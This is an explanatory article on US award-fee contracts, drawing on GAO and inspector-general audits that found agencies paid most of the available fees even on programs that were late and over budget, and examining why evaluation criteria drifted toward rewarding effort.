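# Award-fee contracts and the record of fees paid despite poor performance

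## How an award-fee contract works

An award-fee contract is a United States government contract in which officials judge the contractor's performance to decide how much profit it earns. Usually, the government reimburses the contractor's allowable costs and offers an additional sum, called the fee pool, which the contractor can earn in whole or in part. About every six months, a panel of officials rates the work, and a senior official then decides how much of that period's share of the pool to pay. Agencies use these contracts when work is too uncertain to price in advance and too hard to score by formula, such as building a new satellite or running a government laboratory.

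*Defense Acquisitions* (2005), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, found that the Department of Defense had paid most of the available fee whether or not programs met their goals. The finding would also be relevant to a panel that judged and paid for an AI laboratory's safety effort, because the panel would likewise have to price work that nobody can fully specify beforehand.

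The Defense Department legally committed $157 billion through award-fee and incentive-fee contracts in fiscal years 1999 to 2003, GAO calculated. These contracts made up under 5 percent of its contract actions above $25,000 but about a fifth of the dollars. Agencies across the government spent over $300 billion on contracts with award fees in fiscal years 2004 to 2008, or 14 percent of all procurement spending, according to GAO's *Federal Contracting* (2009). Among the civilian agencies that GAO reviewed, NASA relied on them most. In 2008, about 85 percent of its cost-reimbursement dollars went through award-fee contracts, compared with roughly half at the Department of Energy. The two totals don't show a trend because the earlier one covers only the Defense Department and includes contracts with formula-based fees. Both totals also include the costs that the government paid under the contracts,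 and fees are a small part of each.

### Who bears the cost risk

A government buying trucks can ask for a price and hold the seller to it. Under this kind of firm-fixed-price contract, the contractor keeps whatever it saves and absorbs whatever it overspends, so it has good reason to keep costs down. Fixed prices work poorly when nobody knows what the work will take. A firm that had to quote one for a new kind of engine would either raise the price to cover the worst case or risk insolvency if its estimate was too low. So the government sometimes takes the risk itself and pays the contractor's costs. Under *FAR Overhaul*, the 2026 rewrite of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (the rulebook for federal purchasing), contracting officers may do this only if they cannot define the requirements well enough for a fixed price or cannot estimate the costs accurately enough.

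Under a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract, the government reimburses the contractor's costs and pays the same fee however much the contractor spends. GAO saw the ceiling on what the government will pay as the contractor's only incentive to control cost. Federal law forbids fees set as a percentage of cost, which would raise the contractor's profit with every extra dollar spent.

An incentive fee restores some of the pressure on the contractor by formula. The two sides agree on a target cost, a target fee and a share ratio, which sets how many cents of fee the contractor gains or loses for each dollar under or over the target cost. An award fee relies on the buyer's judgment instead. To see the difference, suppose a job expected to cost $100 million and earn a $10 million profit ends up costing $120 million. In the invented terms below, both incentive contracts take 20 cents of profit from the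 contractor for each dollar of overrun.

| Contract type | Terms | Government pays | Contractor's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm-fixed-price | Price of $110 million | $110 million | Loss of $10 million |
| Fixed-price incentive | Formula, with a price ceiling of $120 million | $120 million | Zero |
| Cost-plus-incentive-fee | Formula, with a minimum fee of $3 million | $126 million | $6 million |
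| Cost-plus-award-fee | Pool of $10 million | $120 million to $130 million | Zero to $10 million, as officials decide |
| Cost-plus-fixed-fee | Fee of $10 million | $130 million | $10 million |

Under a fixed-price incentive contract, the contractor pays all costs above the ceiling. A cost-plus-incentive-fee contract has no such ceiling, and the government keeps reimbursing costs even after the fee has dropped to its minimum. The rows are ordered from most contractor risk to least, which matches GAO's 2009 ranking. The award-fee row is the only one where the result depends on someone's opinion. Agencies can also add an award fee to a fixed-price contract, on top of a price that already includes normal profit, but this is rare. In fiscal 2008, 94 percent of contracts with award fees were cost-reimbursement contracts.

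### Origins in the 1960s

*Cost Analysis of Cost Plus Award Fee Contracts* (Nevel, 1997), a master's report that relies on a 1986 history for this period, identifies the two earliest award-fee contracts. The Navy issued one in July 1962 for logistics on Kwajalein Island in the Pacific, and NASA issued the other in 1963 for research and development on a nuclear-powered rocket engine. NASA and the Defense Department had relied heavily on cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts in the late 1950s, and by the early 1960s they were moving toward formula incentives. Formulas worked fairly well for development and production, where a buyer can name a target. They worked badly for services, on which NASA was spending heavily, because nobody could find a number that measured how well a support operation was run. That explanation fits the Kwajalein contract better than the rocket engine contract, which was for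 research and was presumably hard to write a formula for because nobody yet knew what the engine could do.

The government also kept sole control of the fee decision. Nevel attributes this to the politics of the time, when Congress was legislating for honesty in contract negotiations and critics were complaining of cost overruns and excess profits. Defense regulators allowed the new contract as an experiment in 1963, and two years later a departmental guide still listed it among "exceptional methods". The Air Force wrote its first award-fee contract in 1969, and the Army was the last service to adopt them.

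Award-fee contracts spread from services to the development of weapons and spacecraft, where some users were enthusiastic about them. A 1984 doctoral study of NASA's Shuttle Orbiter program, which Nevel summarizes, concluded that the award fee had contributed to technical success and held down cost growth. Its evidence came largely from interviews with the NASA team, who were in effect vouching for their own contract.

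### The legal condition

The Code of Federal Regulations as it stood in 2002, within the period that GAO audited, allowed a cost-plus-award-fee contract only under three conditions. First, it had to be "neither feasible nor effective" to set objective targets in advance for cost, technical performance or schedule. Second, the contract had to make success more likely by motivating exceptional performance and letting the government consider the conditions under which the contractor worked. Third, the expected benefits had to justify the extra cost of monitoring and evaluation. *Subpart 16.4* of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the later codified text, keeps all three conditions.

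The law treats judgment as a fallback partly because it takes more work. To settle an incentive fee, a contracting officer compares the actual cost with the target at the end of the contract and applies the formula. An award fee requires a round of reports, briefings and meetings every few months for years. This work lets the government evaluate performance in hindsight. A three-month delay may come from bad management or from a part that the government delivered late, and an evaluator who knows which it was can score accordingly.

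Hunt, a management professor at the State University of New York at Buffalo, made the fullest case for award fees in *Use of the Award Fee in Air Force System and Subsystem Acquisition* (1980). Hunt argued that a government buying research and development has to help manage the work and cannot deal with the contractor at arm's length, as buyers do in ordinary markets. Regular evaluations give the government's managers the occasion and the leverage to do this. Hunt therefore thought that attempts to make the scoring "objective" undermined the purpose of the arrangement. Hunt advised against award fees where competition protects the government, where officials can reduce the uncertainty enough to fix a price, or where the evaluations would cost more than they could bring in.

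Nevel also warned that agencies should not use an award fee to avoid the work of setting targets. The worry is fair, because whether a target is "feasible" depends a good deal on how hard someone has tried to write one, and the agency that wants the contract decides whether it is feasible.

*FAR Overhaul* keeps the condition but rewords it as whether the work is "too complex or uncertain" for objective targets. The law firm Wiley (2026) reported in *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* that virtually all federal agencies have adopted the rewritten regulation through interim deviations. The formal rule for this part was open for public comment until October 19, 2026. An executive order of April 2026 has also made fixed-price contracts the default. Under *Agency Implementation of Executive Order 14402* (Rhodes, Tenaglia and colleagues, 2026), agency heads must approve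 a written justification for large contracts of other kinds, starting at $100 million for the Defense Department and $10 million for most civilian agencies. The exemption for research and development contracts is wide, since they accounted for about half the dollars in the sample of award-fee and incentive-fee contracts that GAO examined in 2005.

### The pool, the plan and the people

In a hypothetical contract, a defense agency hires a firm to develop control software for a group of satellites, and both sides expect the job to cost $100 million over five years. The contract has no base fee, which is a fee the firm would receive regardless of how well it performs. The agency divides the $10 million fee pool into ten half-yearly evaluation periods of $1 million each.

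Defense rules at the time of the 2005 audit allowed a base fee of up to 3 percent of contract value, but GAO estimated that about 60 percent of cost-plus-award-fee contracts had no base fee, so the award fee was often the contractor's only possible profit. Most award-fee pools were between 2 and 15 percent of contract value. The most common size was 7 percent, followed by 10 percent. The Space-Based Infrared System High contract had an unusually large pool, at 20 percent.

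Before the work begins, officials write an award-fee plan that sets out the criteria, their weights, the rating scale and the procedure. In the invented contract, technical performance counts for 50 percent of the score, schedule for 30 and cost control for 20. Officials can change the criteria and weights from one period to the next, for example to shift the emphasis to testing once the design is finished.

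The award-fee board rates the contractor and recommends a fee. Its members may come from engineering, logistics, contracting, finance, quality assurance and legal offices, or from the organization that will use the product. GAO noted that on major weapons programs the board generally consists of people from the program office, which manages the acquisition from day to day. The fee-determining official then decides the fee. This official is usually outside the program and senior to the board's members, such as the executive responsible for a weapons acquisition, or the garrison commander when the contract is for services on a base.

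### The eight steps

From the guides of the Air Force, Army and Navy, GAO in 2005 put together a general sequence for each fee decision.

1. Defense officials give their views on the contractor's performance in the period that has just ended. In the Air Force programs that Hunt studied, project officers acted as monitors and noted strong and weak points.
2. Program officials compile this material into a briefing or summary for the board.
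3. The board meets. The contractor may submit an assessment of its own performance and may brief the board.
4. The board considers all the input and recommends a rating.
5. The fee-determining official makes an initial decision and notifies the contracting officer.
6. The contracting officer notifies the contractor, which may appeal to the fee-determining official.
7. The fee-determining official makes a final decision, including whether to carry unearned fee into a later period so that the contractor can try for it again (a practice called rollover).
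8. The contracting officer sends the final decision to the contractor and processes a contract modification, the document that authorizes payment.

The appeal in step 6 goes back to the person who made the decision. The contractor has little recourse after that, because the regulation lets the government decide both the fee and the method for setting it unilaterally, at its own discretion. In 1997, Nevel wrote that the fee was outside the disputes clause, the contract term through which contractors normally challenge the government, and considered this the most distinctive feature of the process.

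The levels of review are also less separate than the sequence suggests. In the 15 Air Force contracts that Hunt examined, the program manager often was not a member of the award-fee organization but usually chose the monitors. The manager's briefings and recommendations also usually determined what the board and the fee-determining official decided.

### One period, from scores to payment

Suppose that in the third half-year of the invented contract, the software passes its tests but arrives two months late, and the firm spends $11 million against a budget of $10 million. The board scores each criterion out of 100 and recommends a weighted total of 80. The fee-determining official thinks the board was too lenient about the delay and cuts the schedule score from 70 to 50. The firm appeals with records showing that the government delivered some test equipment three weeks late, and the official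 raises the schedule score to 60. Under this plan, each point of the weighted total earns 1 percent of the $1 million fee available for the period. Other plans convert scores to fees differently.

| Criterion | Weight | Board's recommendation | Initial decision | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical performance | 50% | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Schedule | 30% | 70 | 50 | 60 |
| Cost control | 20% | 70 | 70 | 70 |
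| Weighted score | | 80 | 74 | 77 |
| Fee | | $800,000 | $740,000 | $770,000 |

The contracting officer processes a modification for $770,000, leaving $230,000 of unearned fee. According to GAO in 2009, an agency can put unearned fee back into the program for other work under the contract, return it to the Treasury, spend it elsewhere if it is still available, or roll it over where the rules permit.

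The government also reimburses the full $11 million of costs. A score of zero would have saved it only $1 million, the size of the overrun in that half-year alone. If the whole contract ran $20 million over and the official refused to award any fee for five years, the government would still pay $10 million more than it had planned. An award fee therefore gives the government little protection against an overrun, and is worth offering only if it changes what the contractor does beforehand.

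Accounts Hunt heard from a small group of experienced contractor staff suggest that award fees did influence contractors. Senior managers treated the scores as a report card on their program managers, and the program managers gained a stronger claim on the company's resources. Few firms passed any of the money on as bonuses. As far as Hunt could tell, the main effect was to make firms highly responsive to direction from the government's program office. Whether that helped a program finish on time and within budget would depend on what the program office asked for.

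## How much fee was paid, and for what results

An award fee gives officials leverage only if they are willing to withhold it. By 2004, senior Defense Department officials worried that programs were paying large fees to contractors whose work was late, over budget and in technical trouble. A Senate subcommittee asked GAO to determine whether award and incentive fees were working. The department did not track how much it paid in fees, so the auditors had to compile the figures from individual contract records.

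### A sample of 93 contracts

GAO sampled 93 of the 597 award-fee and incentive-fee contracts that were active in fiscal years 1999 to 2003 and had at least one contract action worth $10 million or more. It included all 12 contracts on which such actions totaled more than $2 billion and chose the other 81 at random, with the military services represented proportionally. The 93 contracts accounted for $51.6 billion, almost a third of the money the department committed through these contract types in those years.

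Twenty-seven of the contracts had only an incentive fee. The other 66 had an award fee, and 14 of those also had an incentive fee. The offices in charge could supply complete payment records for 63 of the 66, which had gone through 572 evaluation periods. The auditors also gave a standard questionnaire to the contracting and program officials on 92 of the 93 contracts.

Because most of its sample was random, GAO could estimate figures for all 597 contracts. At the 95 percent confidence level, its percentages are accurate to within 10 points either way and its dollar totals to within 25 percent, unless it noted otherwise. It estimated that the department had paid $8 billion in award fees, so the true figure could be anywhere from $6 billion to $10 billion. That total covers more than five years because the auditors counted every evaluation period since each contract began, and the oldest contracts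 dated from fiscal 1991.

The auditors drew their sample from a federal database that was not very reliable. When they checked 30 contracts against other records, 10 had a wrong or incomplete contract type. Only three of those errors would have put a contract in the wrong group, though, and the auditors judged the data good enough to use.

### How little the payments varied

The median contractor had received 90 percent of the award fee available to date, after GAO adjusted for rollover. Across the contracts in the sample, the share ranged from 36 to 100 percent. For single evaluation periods, the median was 93 percent. Contractors received 70 percent or less of the available fee in only 9 percent of periods, and nothing in 1 percent.

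In the invented satellite-software contract, the firm received $770,000 of the $1 million available. Under a median decision, it would have received $930,000.

The period-by-period data show few sharp cuts in fees. This rules out one innocent explanation for the high totals over whole contracts, that officials cut fees hard when something went wrong and restored the money once the contractor had fixed it.

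If the threat of losing fee works, contractors perform well and collect nearly all of it. A median of 90 percent could therefore come from a system that worked perfectly or from one that had no effect. Telling the two apart requires looking at what the government got for its money.

### Four programs that missed their goals

GAO singled out four weapons programs whose main contractors had together received $1.7 billion in award fees. It measured each program's cost growth and delay against its baseline, the official plan for its cost and schedule.

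| Program | Growth in research and development cost | Delay | Award fee paid to main contractor | Share of available fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comanche helicopter | $3.7 billion (41%) | 33 months | $202.5 million | 85% |
| F/A-22 fighter | $10.2 billion (47%) | 27 months | $848.7 million | 91% |
| Joint Strike Fighter | $10.1 billion (30%) | 11 months | $494.0 million | 100% |
| Space-Based Infrared System High | $3.7 billion (99.5%) | More than 12 months | $160.4 million | 74% |

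The Joint Strike Fighter's figure is 100 percent even though the contractor did not earn every dollar when the program first offered it. The contractor could still try again for all the rest, so the auditors did not count that money as lost. The F/A-22 program also paid its engine contractor 89 percent of the available award fee, and the Joint Strike Fighter program paid its engine contractor 100 percent. The department revised the F/A-22's baseline 14 times and canceled Comanche in 2004.

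The fees were small compared with the overruns. The $848.7 million paid to the F/A-22's main contractor equals about a twelfth of that program's cost growth. The score, which Hunt described as a report card, may have mattered more than the money, but on the F/A-22 it averaged 91 percent while costs rose by almost half.

The fees bore some relation to results. In the table, the program whose costs doubled has the lowest share, and the one with the least cost growth has the highest. Four programs chosen for their poor results can't establish a pattern, but GAO's totals also suggest one. Major development programs missing their goals had 52 percent of the available award-fee dollars in the sample but 46 percent of the dollars paid, so officials may have paid these programs' contractors at a somewhat lower rate than others. Part of that gap could also come from fees reserved for periods that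 had not yet occurred.

The Defense Department later found a similar tendency in its own data, GAO reported in 2009. The department collected data on 576 contract actions from 2007 and could compare fees with cost and schedule efficiency on 137 of them, which accounted for 67 percent of the award fees paid. Contractors earned less when either cost or schedule efficiency was below 90 percent. A cost efficiency below 90 percent means roughly that each dollar spent produced less than 90 cents' worth of the planned work. The department's median payment that year was still 93 percent. Poor results apparently lowered the fee, but usually by only a few points from a very high starting level.

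### High fees at NASA

GAO's *NASA Procurement* (2007) examined the space agency's ten largest award-fee contracts from fiscal years 2002 to 2004, worth more than $31 billion in all. NASA had paid between 80 and 99 percent of the available fee on each contract, and 90 percent on average, for a total of almost $1 billion. Unlike the defense figures, this average can't be projected beyond the contracts examined, because the auditors chose them by size.

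Three of the ten contracts were for a finished product, so the auditors could compare the result with the original plan. NASA had paid over 90 percent of the available fee on all three.

The largest contract was Boeing's for the International Space Station. Its cost rose from $5.6 billion to $13 billion and the completion of assembly slipped by eight years, while Boeing received $425.3 million in award fees, or 92 percent of the amount available. Much of the cost growth and delay was outside Boeing's control, because NASA had expanded the work, the loss of the shuttle Columbia had delayed assembly, and the international partners had caused other delays. But Boeing had also overrun its costs and expected a further overrun of $76 million before the contract ended.

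The contractor for the Earth Observing System Data and Information System, which processes data from NASA's satellites, received 97 percent of the fee, or $103.2 million. Technical, schedule and cost problems forced a major restructuring. The contract's cost rose from $766 million to $1.2 billion, and the work finished more than two years late.

The smallest of the three was for Landsat-7, a satellite that photographs the Earth's surface. It launched nine months late, and the contract's cost rose by 20 percent to $409.6 million even though the scope of the work had shrunk significantly. NASA paid the contractor more than $17 million, or 99 percent of the available fee.

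The other seven contracts were for services, and the auditors had no comparable plan to check them against. Two of the seven had the lowest payments of all ten contracts, both at 80 percent. One of these payments went to the contractor that ran NASA's space operations, and NASA chose not to use its option to extend that contract for another five years. GAO gives no reason for the decision, but it may mean that NASA considered 80 percent a poor score.

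### Energy, health and homeland security

In its 2009 audit, GAO collected payment data from three more departments. The data cover every award-fee contract on which those departments committed more than $50 million in fiscal years 2004 to 2008, so there is no sampling error for contracts of that size. The last column below is the total fee paid divided by the total fee available.

| Department | Evaluation periods | Fee available | Fee paid | Median share paid | Pooled share paid |
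|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 115 | $978 million | $830 million | 91% | 85% |
| Health and Human Services | 41 | $23 million | $20 million | 95% | 87% |
| Homeland Security | 54 | $74 million | $58 million | 83% | 78% |

Homeland Security was noticeably stricter than the others. The auditors had data on 645 evaluation periods across these departments plus the Defense Department and NASA. Contractors earned no fee in six of those periods, or about 1 percent, the same share as in the defense audit four years earlier.

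Energy's pooled share is six points below its median because the two figures weight the periods differently. The median counts every period equally, whether $100,000 or $50 million in fee was available, and it is unaffected by how low the share fell in the worst periods. The pooled share counts every dollar equally, so periods with more fee available affect it more. Either of the hypothetical cases below would produce a gap like Energy's.

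| Invented case | Share of fee paid in each of five periods | Median | Pooled share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every period offers $10 million | 95%, 93%, 91%, 85%, 60% | 91% | 85% |
| Four periods offer $5 million each, and the last offers $30 million | 95%, 93%, 91%, 88%, 80% | 91% | 85% |

In the first row, one very bad period pulls down the total. In the second, no period goes very badly, but the largest fee pool gets the lowest rating. Energy's published totals fit either explanation or a mixture of both. The median better reflects what evaluators usually decided, while the pooled share better reflects what the department spent. Energy held back $148 million, more than one would expect from a median of 91 percent.

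### Who caused the failures

By these figures, agencies seldom withhold much of a contractor's fee for poor results. Some contractors may still have deserved the money, because a program can fail through no fault of the company doing the work. GAO said that its auditors had not investigated who was responsible for the poor results at NASA, and it therefore drew no conclusion about whether the fee on any particular contract was appropriate.

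In the defense audit, GAO wrote that the department and its contractors shared responsibility for program outcomes. It said that problems often began because programs compete for funding and companies compete for contracts, which gives both a reason to underestimate costs and promise too much. An overrun therefore partly measures how unrealistic the plan was. If a company wins a competition by promising to build for $70 million what any competent firm would need $100 million to build, the program will overrun by 43 percent even with faultless management, a larger overrun than Comanche's.

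An evaluator who understood this could reasonably give the company a high score, but should then record the allowance. Some researchers whose work GAO reviewed found so little written explanation for ratings that they concluded agencies were paying fees without adequate justification. If ratings commonly lacked explanation, nobody outside the program could tell whether an allowance was fair or too lenient.

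Officials sometimes defended poor results in a way that undermined the case for the fee. An Army contract for destroying chemical weapons included incentive fees for meeting four milestones. The contractor missed the third, and the program fell more than a year behind. The department attributed this to unforeseen technical difficulties and told GAO that no contract language could have changed the outcome. That may well be true, and it would clear the contractor of blame, but it would also mean that the incentive fee could not have changed the outcome.

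### The department's reply and a later defense

In its formal reply of December 2005, the Defense Department did not dispute the payment figures. It agreed with three of GAO's seven recommendations, including one to base fees more on outcomes, and partly agreed with the other four. It promised a policy memorandum by the end of March 2006 and, by June, a study of what fee data to collect and how to measure whether fees worked.

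The main disagreement was over whether contractors should earn award fees for merely doing what their contracts required. GAO wanted agencies to pay award fees only for better than satisfactory work. The department replied that some fee for satisfactory work was "fair and reasonable", because it used these contracts where objective incentives did not suit the job. GAO answered that a base fee could pay for satisfactory work. But most of the department's cost-plus-award-fee contracts had no base fee. Under GAO's rule, a contractor that met every requirement of such a contract would have earned no profit unless the agency also changed the contract.

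Gill (2011), who worked at the Air Force's Space and Missile Systems Center, presented *Why Didn't the DoD Defend Their FDO's Listed in GAO Report 06-66?* at a Naval Postgraduate School symposium. Gill argued that the department had accepted the report's findings too easily and, in doing so, had let its own fee-determining officials (FDOs) appear incompetent or negligent. In Gill's view, the department's leaders found it more expedient to stop using award fees than to defend them.

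Gill mainly argues that the auditors and the program managers meant different things by success. The auditors looked at cost and schedule. Program managers cared most about whether the system would work when soldiers needed it, and they regarded overruns and delays as normal in developing new technology. Gill's example is GPS, which ran late and over budget during its early development. People doubted that it was technically possible or would be useful to the military, but they forgot these doubts, and the delays and overruns, once it worked.

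This argument has some merit. GAO mentions technical problems on the four programs, but the results in its table are cost growth, delay and the number of revised baselines, none of which measures how well the aircraft or satellites performed. However, GPS is a favorable example that Gill chose knowing how it turned out, and many people may also have expected great things of programs that came to nothing. Comanche never entered service, and its contractor still received 85 percent of the fee. The argument also makes it very hard to show that any fee was wrong. If success becomes clear only years after delivery, officials who decide a fee every six months can't know whether they are rewarding it.

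Gill also complained that the auditors had failed to distinguish contracts on which the award fee was the contractor's whole profit from those on which it was a bonus. GAO did discuss the two kinds separately, but its recommendation on satisfactory work treated them alike, so Gill's objection is reasonable on that point.

In the slides for the talk, *Why Didn't the DOD Defend Their FDO's?* (2011), Gill conceded that the process has a fundamental flaw, which is that officials must judge programs whose success reflects on their own careers. If so, the officials' satisfaction is poor evidence that the contractors earned the money.

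### Whether the fees changed anything

Even if everyone agreed on what success meant and who was to blame, the payment figures would not show how the same programs would have gone without award fees. The F/A-22 overran by 47 percent, but it might have overrun by the same amount, or by 60 percent, if its contractor had had no fee to lose.

Officials who ran the contracts generally believed that the fees helped. From their questionnaire answers, GAO estimated that incentive provisions had improved performance on 77 percent of contracts. This figure covers both award-fee and incentive-fee contracts and rests on the opinions of people with a stake in the answer. Officials said award fees made contractors' management more responsive and attentive, even on programs that missed their goals. Their view is consistent with the auditors' findings, since a contractor can respond to the government faster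 and still deliver an aircraft late.

When GAO asked program officials for its 2009 audit how much of that was due to award fees, they could not separate the effect of the fees from that of other motives, such as a contractor's wish to protect its reputation.

Tying the fee strictly to results can keep the government from paying it for failed work, but it does not ensure that the work succeeds on time. The Missile Defense Agency made this change in 2002 for the Airborne Laser, a weapon carried on an aircraft. Until then, the contractor had received 95 percent of the available fee despite repeated cost increases and delays. The new plan made $73.6 million depend on a successful demonstration by December 2004. The contractor missed the deadline and received none of that money, according to GAO. By then, the department had raised the contract's cost ceiling from about $2 billion to $3.6 billion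 and extended the work by more than three years.

Contractors also overran on many contracts with formula-based fees, which adjust automatically to costs. Of the 27 contracts in the 2005 sample that had only an incentive fee, 14 had exceeded the target price or were expected to. The projected overrun on one Navy transport ship was at least 139 percent. An earlier audit, GAO's *Incentive Contracts* (1987), covered fixed-price contracts with incentive formulas. Of the 62 that had reached a final price, 33 came in over target, 27 under and two exactly on it.

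GAO argued that fees had little effect on cost, citing research from the 1960s that included Frederic Scherer's *The Weapons Acquisition Process* (1964) and a study at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. GAO summarized this research as finding that incentive fees do not make contractors more efficient, partly because contractors can care more about getting future government work than about profit on the current contract.

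*A Reappraisal of Incentive Contracting Experience* (Fisher, 1968), a RAND study, analyzed 1,007 Air Force contracts completed in fiscal years 1959 to 1966. Contracts with incentive formulas often came in under their target cost, but Fisher concluded that the savings came neither from the incentives nor from better cost control. The formulas gave contractors a reason to negotiate higher targets. A firm that expects to spend $100 million but negotiates a $110 million target can come in $10 million under without saving anything. If it keeps 20 cents of each dollar under the target, it earns an extra $2 million. A companion paper, *Improving the Effectiveness of Incentive Contracting* (Fisher, 1968), recommended more competition and better cost estimates to make the targets realistic.

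Oliver Williamson, an economist who later won the Nobel prize, wrote at RAND in 1965 that uncertainty about the work gave contractors enough room to adapt to whatever controls the government imposed, and often to defeat them (quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Reducing uncertainty and discretion in development contracts*, 2022). He proposed dividing a development project into technically separate parts under separate contracts, so that the government could measure performance more objectively.

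This research bears only indirectly on award fees. Fisher studied fees set by formula, and the first award-fee contract was two years old when Scherer's book came out. When officials set the fee by judgment, they can take a padded cost target into account, so a contractor can't profit from the padding in quite the same way. There is less evidence on award fees themselves. In one study that GAO cited, contractors said that award fees motivated them to some extent but did not significantly improve performance by themselves.

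In *Can Profit Policy and Contract Incentives Improve Defense Contract Outcomes?*, a study for the Defense Department, Arnold, McNicol and Fasana (2009) found that costs generally grew less on contracts with incentive or award fees than on contracts without them. They warned that this did not prove the fees worked. Agencies tend to choose contracts that put more risk on the contractor when the project itself is less risky, and such projects would overrun less under any contract. Contractors may also bargain for a higher target cost in return for accepting the risk. Costs would then grow less, but the government could end up paying as much or more. The same caution applies to critics who compare award-fee contracts with fixed-price ones, since agencies are supposed to reserve award fees for work that is hard to specify.

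Arnold and colleagues also described how profits from later production could outweigh any fee on a development contract. The company that develops a weapon usually goes on to produce it, and production is comparatively profitable. Companies therefore compete to design the system the military will like best, even if a cheaper design would earn them a better development fee. Arnold and colleagues thought the existing fee rules had no realistic prospect of greatly improving average results.

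Better data might have narrowed the disagreement. The Defense Department's 2007 data covered cost and schedule efficiency but not the circumstances behind them, which the department considered critical to deciding an award fee. NASA told GAO that it had not assessed the effectiveness of its award fees since rewriting its policy in the 1990s, and it agreed to set up a system for collecting data. NASA's inspector general later found that the agency had not collected the required data on its award-fee contracts.

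## What evaluators were asked to score

NASA officials told GAO that they were satisfied with the results of the contracts in its 2007 audit, including the three that were badly over budget and behind schedule. They had scored each contractor against the criteria in its award-fee plan, and the contractors had generally done well on them. An evaluator who follows the plan can still award nearly all the fee on a troubled program if most of the points are for something other than results.

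### Effort and results

NASA's award-fee guide divides criteria into outcomes, outputs and inputs. An outcome criterion compares the result of an activity with its purpose. An output criterion counts or records activity. An input criterion covers the processes that should lead to a good result, such as testing procedures, subcontracting plans and inventory control. In the invented satellite-software contract, evaluators could score whether the software keeps the satellites on course (an outcome), how many modules the firm has tested (an output) or how well it organizes its testing (an input).

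NASA prefers evaluators to score outcomes. Its guide says outcomes are the best indicator of success and take the least work to administer, and warns that scoring intermediate processes may divert a contractor's attention from the result.

Outputs and inputs both measure effort. A criterion can measure either effort or results whether or not it takes judgment to score, as four criteria from contracts that GAO examined illustrate.

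| | Evaluators can measure it | Evaluators have to judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | Staffing matches the forecast number of calls | Corporate management is responsive |
| Result | A missile hits its target in a flight test | A naval system works well with the Aegis destroyer |

An agency can therefore write a precise, numerical criterion that still rewards effort, and it can judge results without a formula.

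### Plans that paid for effort

On a Navy shipbuilding contract in the 2005 audit, half of the award fee, or $28 million, depended on management criteria. According to GAO, these included how responsive the contractor was to its government customers, how accurate its contract proposals were and whether it delivered required data on time. These criteria have some value to the Navy, since ignored questions and sloppy proposals can delay decisions, but the contractor could in principle have earned the whole $28 million on a ship that was years late.

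GAO found in 2009 that the Department of Health and Human Services used 19 performance categories to set the fee on a call-center contract. Some measured results, such as response times, while others measured effort, such as whether the contractor scheduled enough staff for the expected calls. The department has little reason to pay extra for staffing if callers are already getting through quickly, and the contractor can still earn points for a staffing plan that fails to achieve this.

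Some criteria were so vague that it was unclear what they rewarded. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Improvements in Cost-Plus-Award-Fee Processes Are Needed* (2010) covered 24 contracts, and none of their plans had clear and measurable criteria. One plan listed "quality of planning" among its standards. On 21 of the contracts, the criteria simply required the contractor to do what the contract already required, such as assigning qualified people to the work. The auditors interviewed eight officials who monitored an information-technology contract, and each interpreted the ratings differently. One thought an "excellent" contractor could make one error on a task, while another would have allowed three.

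### Many small criteria

A plan can include the right results but give them too little weight. NASA's guide recommends a few broad factors, such as technical performance, project management and cost control, with a limited number of subfactors under each. It warns that a long list reduces the emphasis on each item and makes it easier to overlook.

The plan for the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which the California Institute of Technology runs for NASA, had three main factors. GAO counted 96 subfactors under them in fiscal 2004 and 108 in fiscal 2005. Evaluators on a life-sciences support contract scored as many as 50 subtasks for a single task order. The Landsat-7 plan had 38 subfactors and elements under its main factors, plus nine further criteria, including communication and resourcefulness. One of the 38 was the weekly scheduling of teleconferences to check whether the work was on schedule.

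In the invented contract, where schedule counted for 30 percent of the score, the two-month delay cost the firm $120,000 of the $1 million available. If the plan had instead listed 100 equally weighted subfactors, only three of them about schedule, a score of zero on all three would have cost the firm $30,000.

The laboratory's long list was partly excusable because its contract covered about 500 active task orders. NASA told the auditors that it had cut the list to 57 subfactors for fiscal 2006 and planned to use 45 the next year. Landsat-7 is also a less damning case than its 99 percent payment suggests, because that figure includes six years of fee that depended on the satellite meeting the government's requirements in orbit.

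NASA's guide conservatively estimated that running the award-fee process over a five-year contract would cost $387,000. A later audit by NASA's Office of Inspector General (OIG) estimated that evaluations on contracts with problems such as undefined performance objectives cost about $7.4 million.

### Why plans drift toward effort

Officials have to score the contractor every six months, but a development program may go years without producing anything they can test. Eighteen months into a satellite program, they can see how the contractor runs meetings, answers letters and staffs its teams, but not yet whether the satellite works. NASA officials told GAO that a contractor's performance on a satellite becomes meaningless without a successful launch.

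Frequent evaluation works better when results come quickly. Officials renovating the Pentagon evaluated three construction contracts every quarter, and GAO considered this successful because the officials could easily assess short-term progress. GAO doubted that quarterly or even semiannual evaluations would yield meaningful information on a long development program.

Timing can't explain the call-center contract, though, since a manager can check response times every day. Part of the explanation may be that award fees are legally reserved for work without objective targets, which encourages officials to fill the plan with qualities such as cooperation and responsiveness. Fairness probably matters too. NASA's guide advises evaluators to choose subfactors over which the contractor has effective control, and a contractor has more control over its own procedures than over a program's outcome.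 The firm in the invented contract, for example, could not make the government deliver test equipment on time.

For contracts that end in a product, NASA devised a system in which officials evaluate the work every six months but treat each payment as provisional. When the contractor delivers the product, officials evaluate its quality, total cost and timeliness, and the contractor may keep the fee, receive more or have to refund some of it. An intercontinental ballistic missile program in the Defense Department's sample had a similar provision, which let officials recover fees from earlier periods if they later discovered overruns or defects. The three product contracts that GAO audited at NASA all began before 1995, around the time the agency was rewriting its policy, so their high payments are a weak test of this approach.

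### Three programs that tied fees to results

The Airborne Laser program gives the starkest comparison, because the same contractor worked on the same weapon under two sets of criteria. Boeing announced in *Airborne Laser Program Wins 100 Percent Award Fee* (1998) that its team had earned all of the fee available for April to September 1998, more than $6.1 million. Program management and technical achievement each counted for half of the score. The cost of the contract then doubled, from $1.02 billion to $2.12 billion, through five major revisions between April 1999 and July 2003, according to Laser Focus World's *Airborne Laser is behind schedule and over budget*.

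After the Missile Defense Agency tied the fee to a successful demonstration in June 2002, the contractor's share of the available fee fell from 95 percent to nothing.

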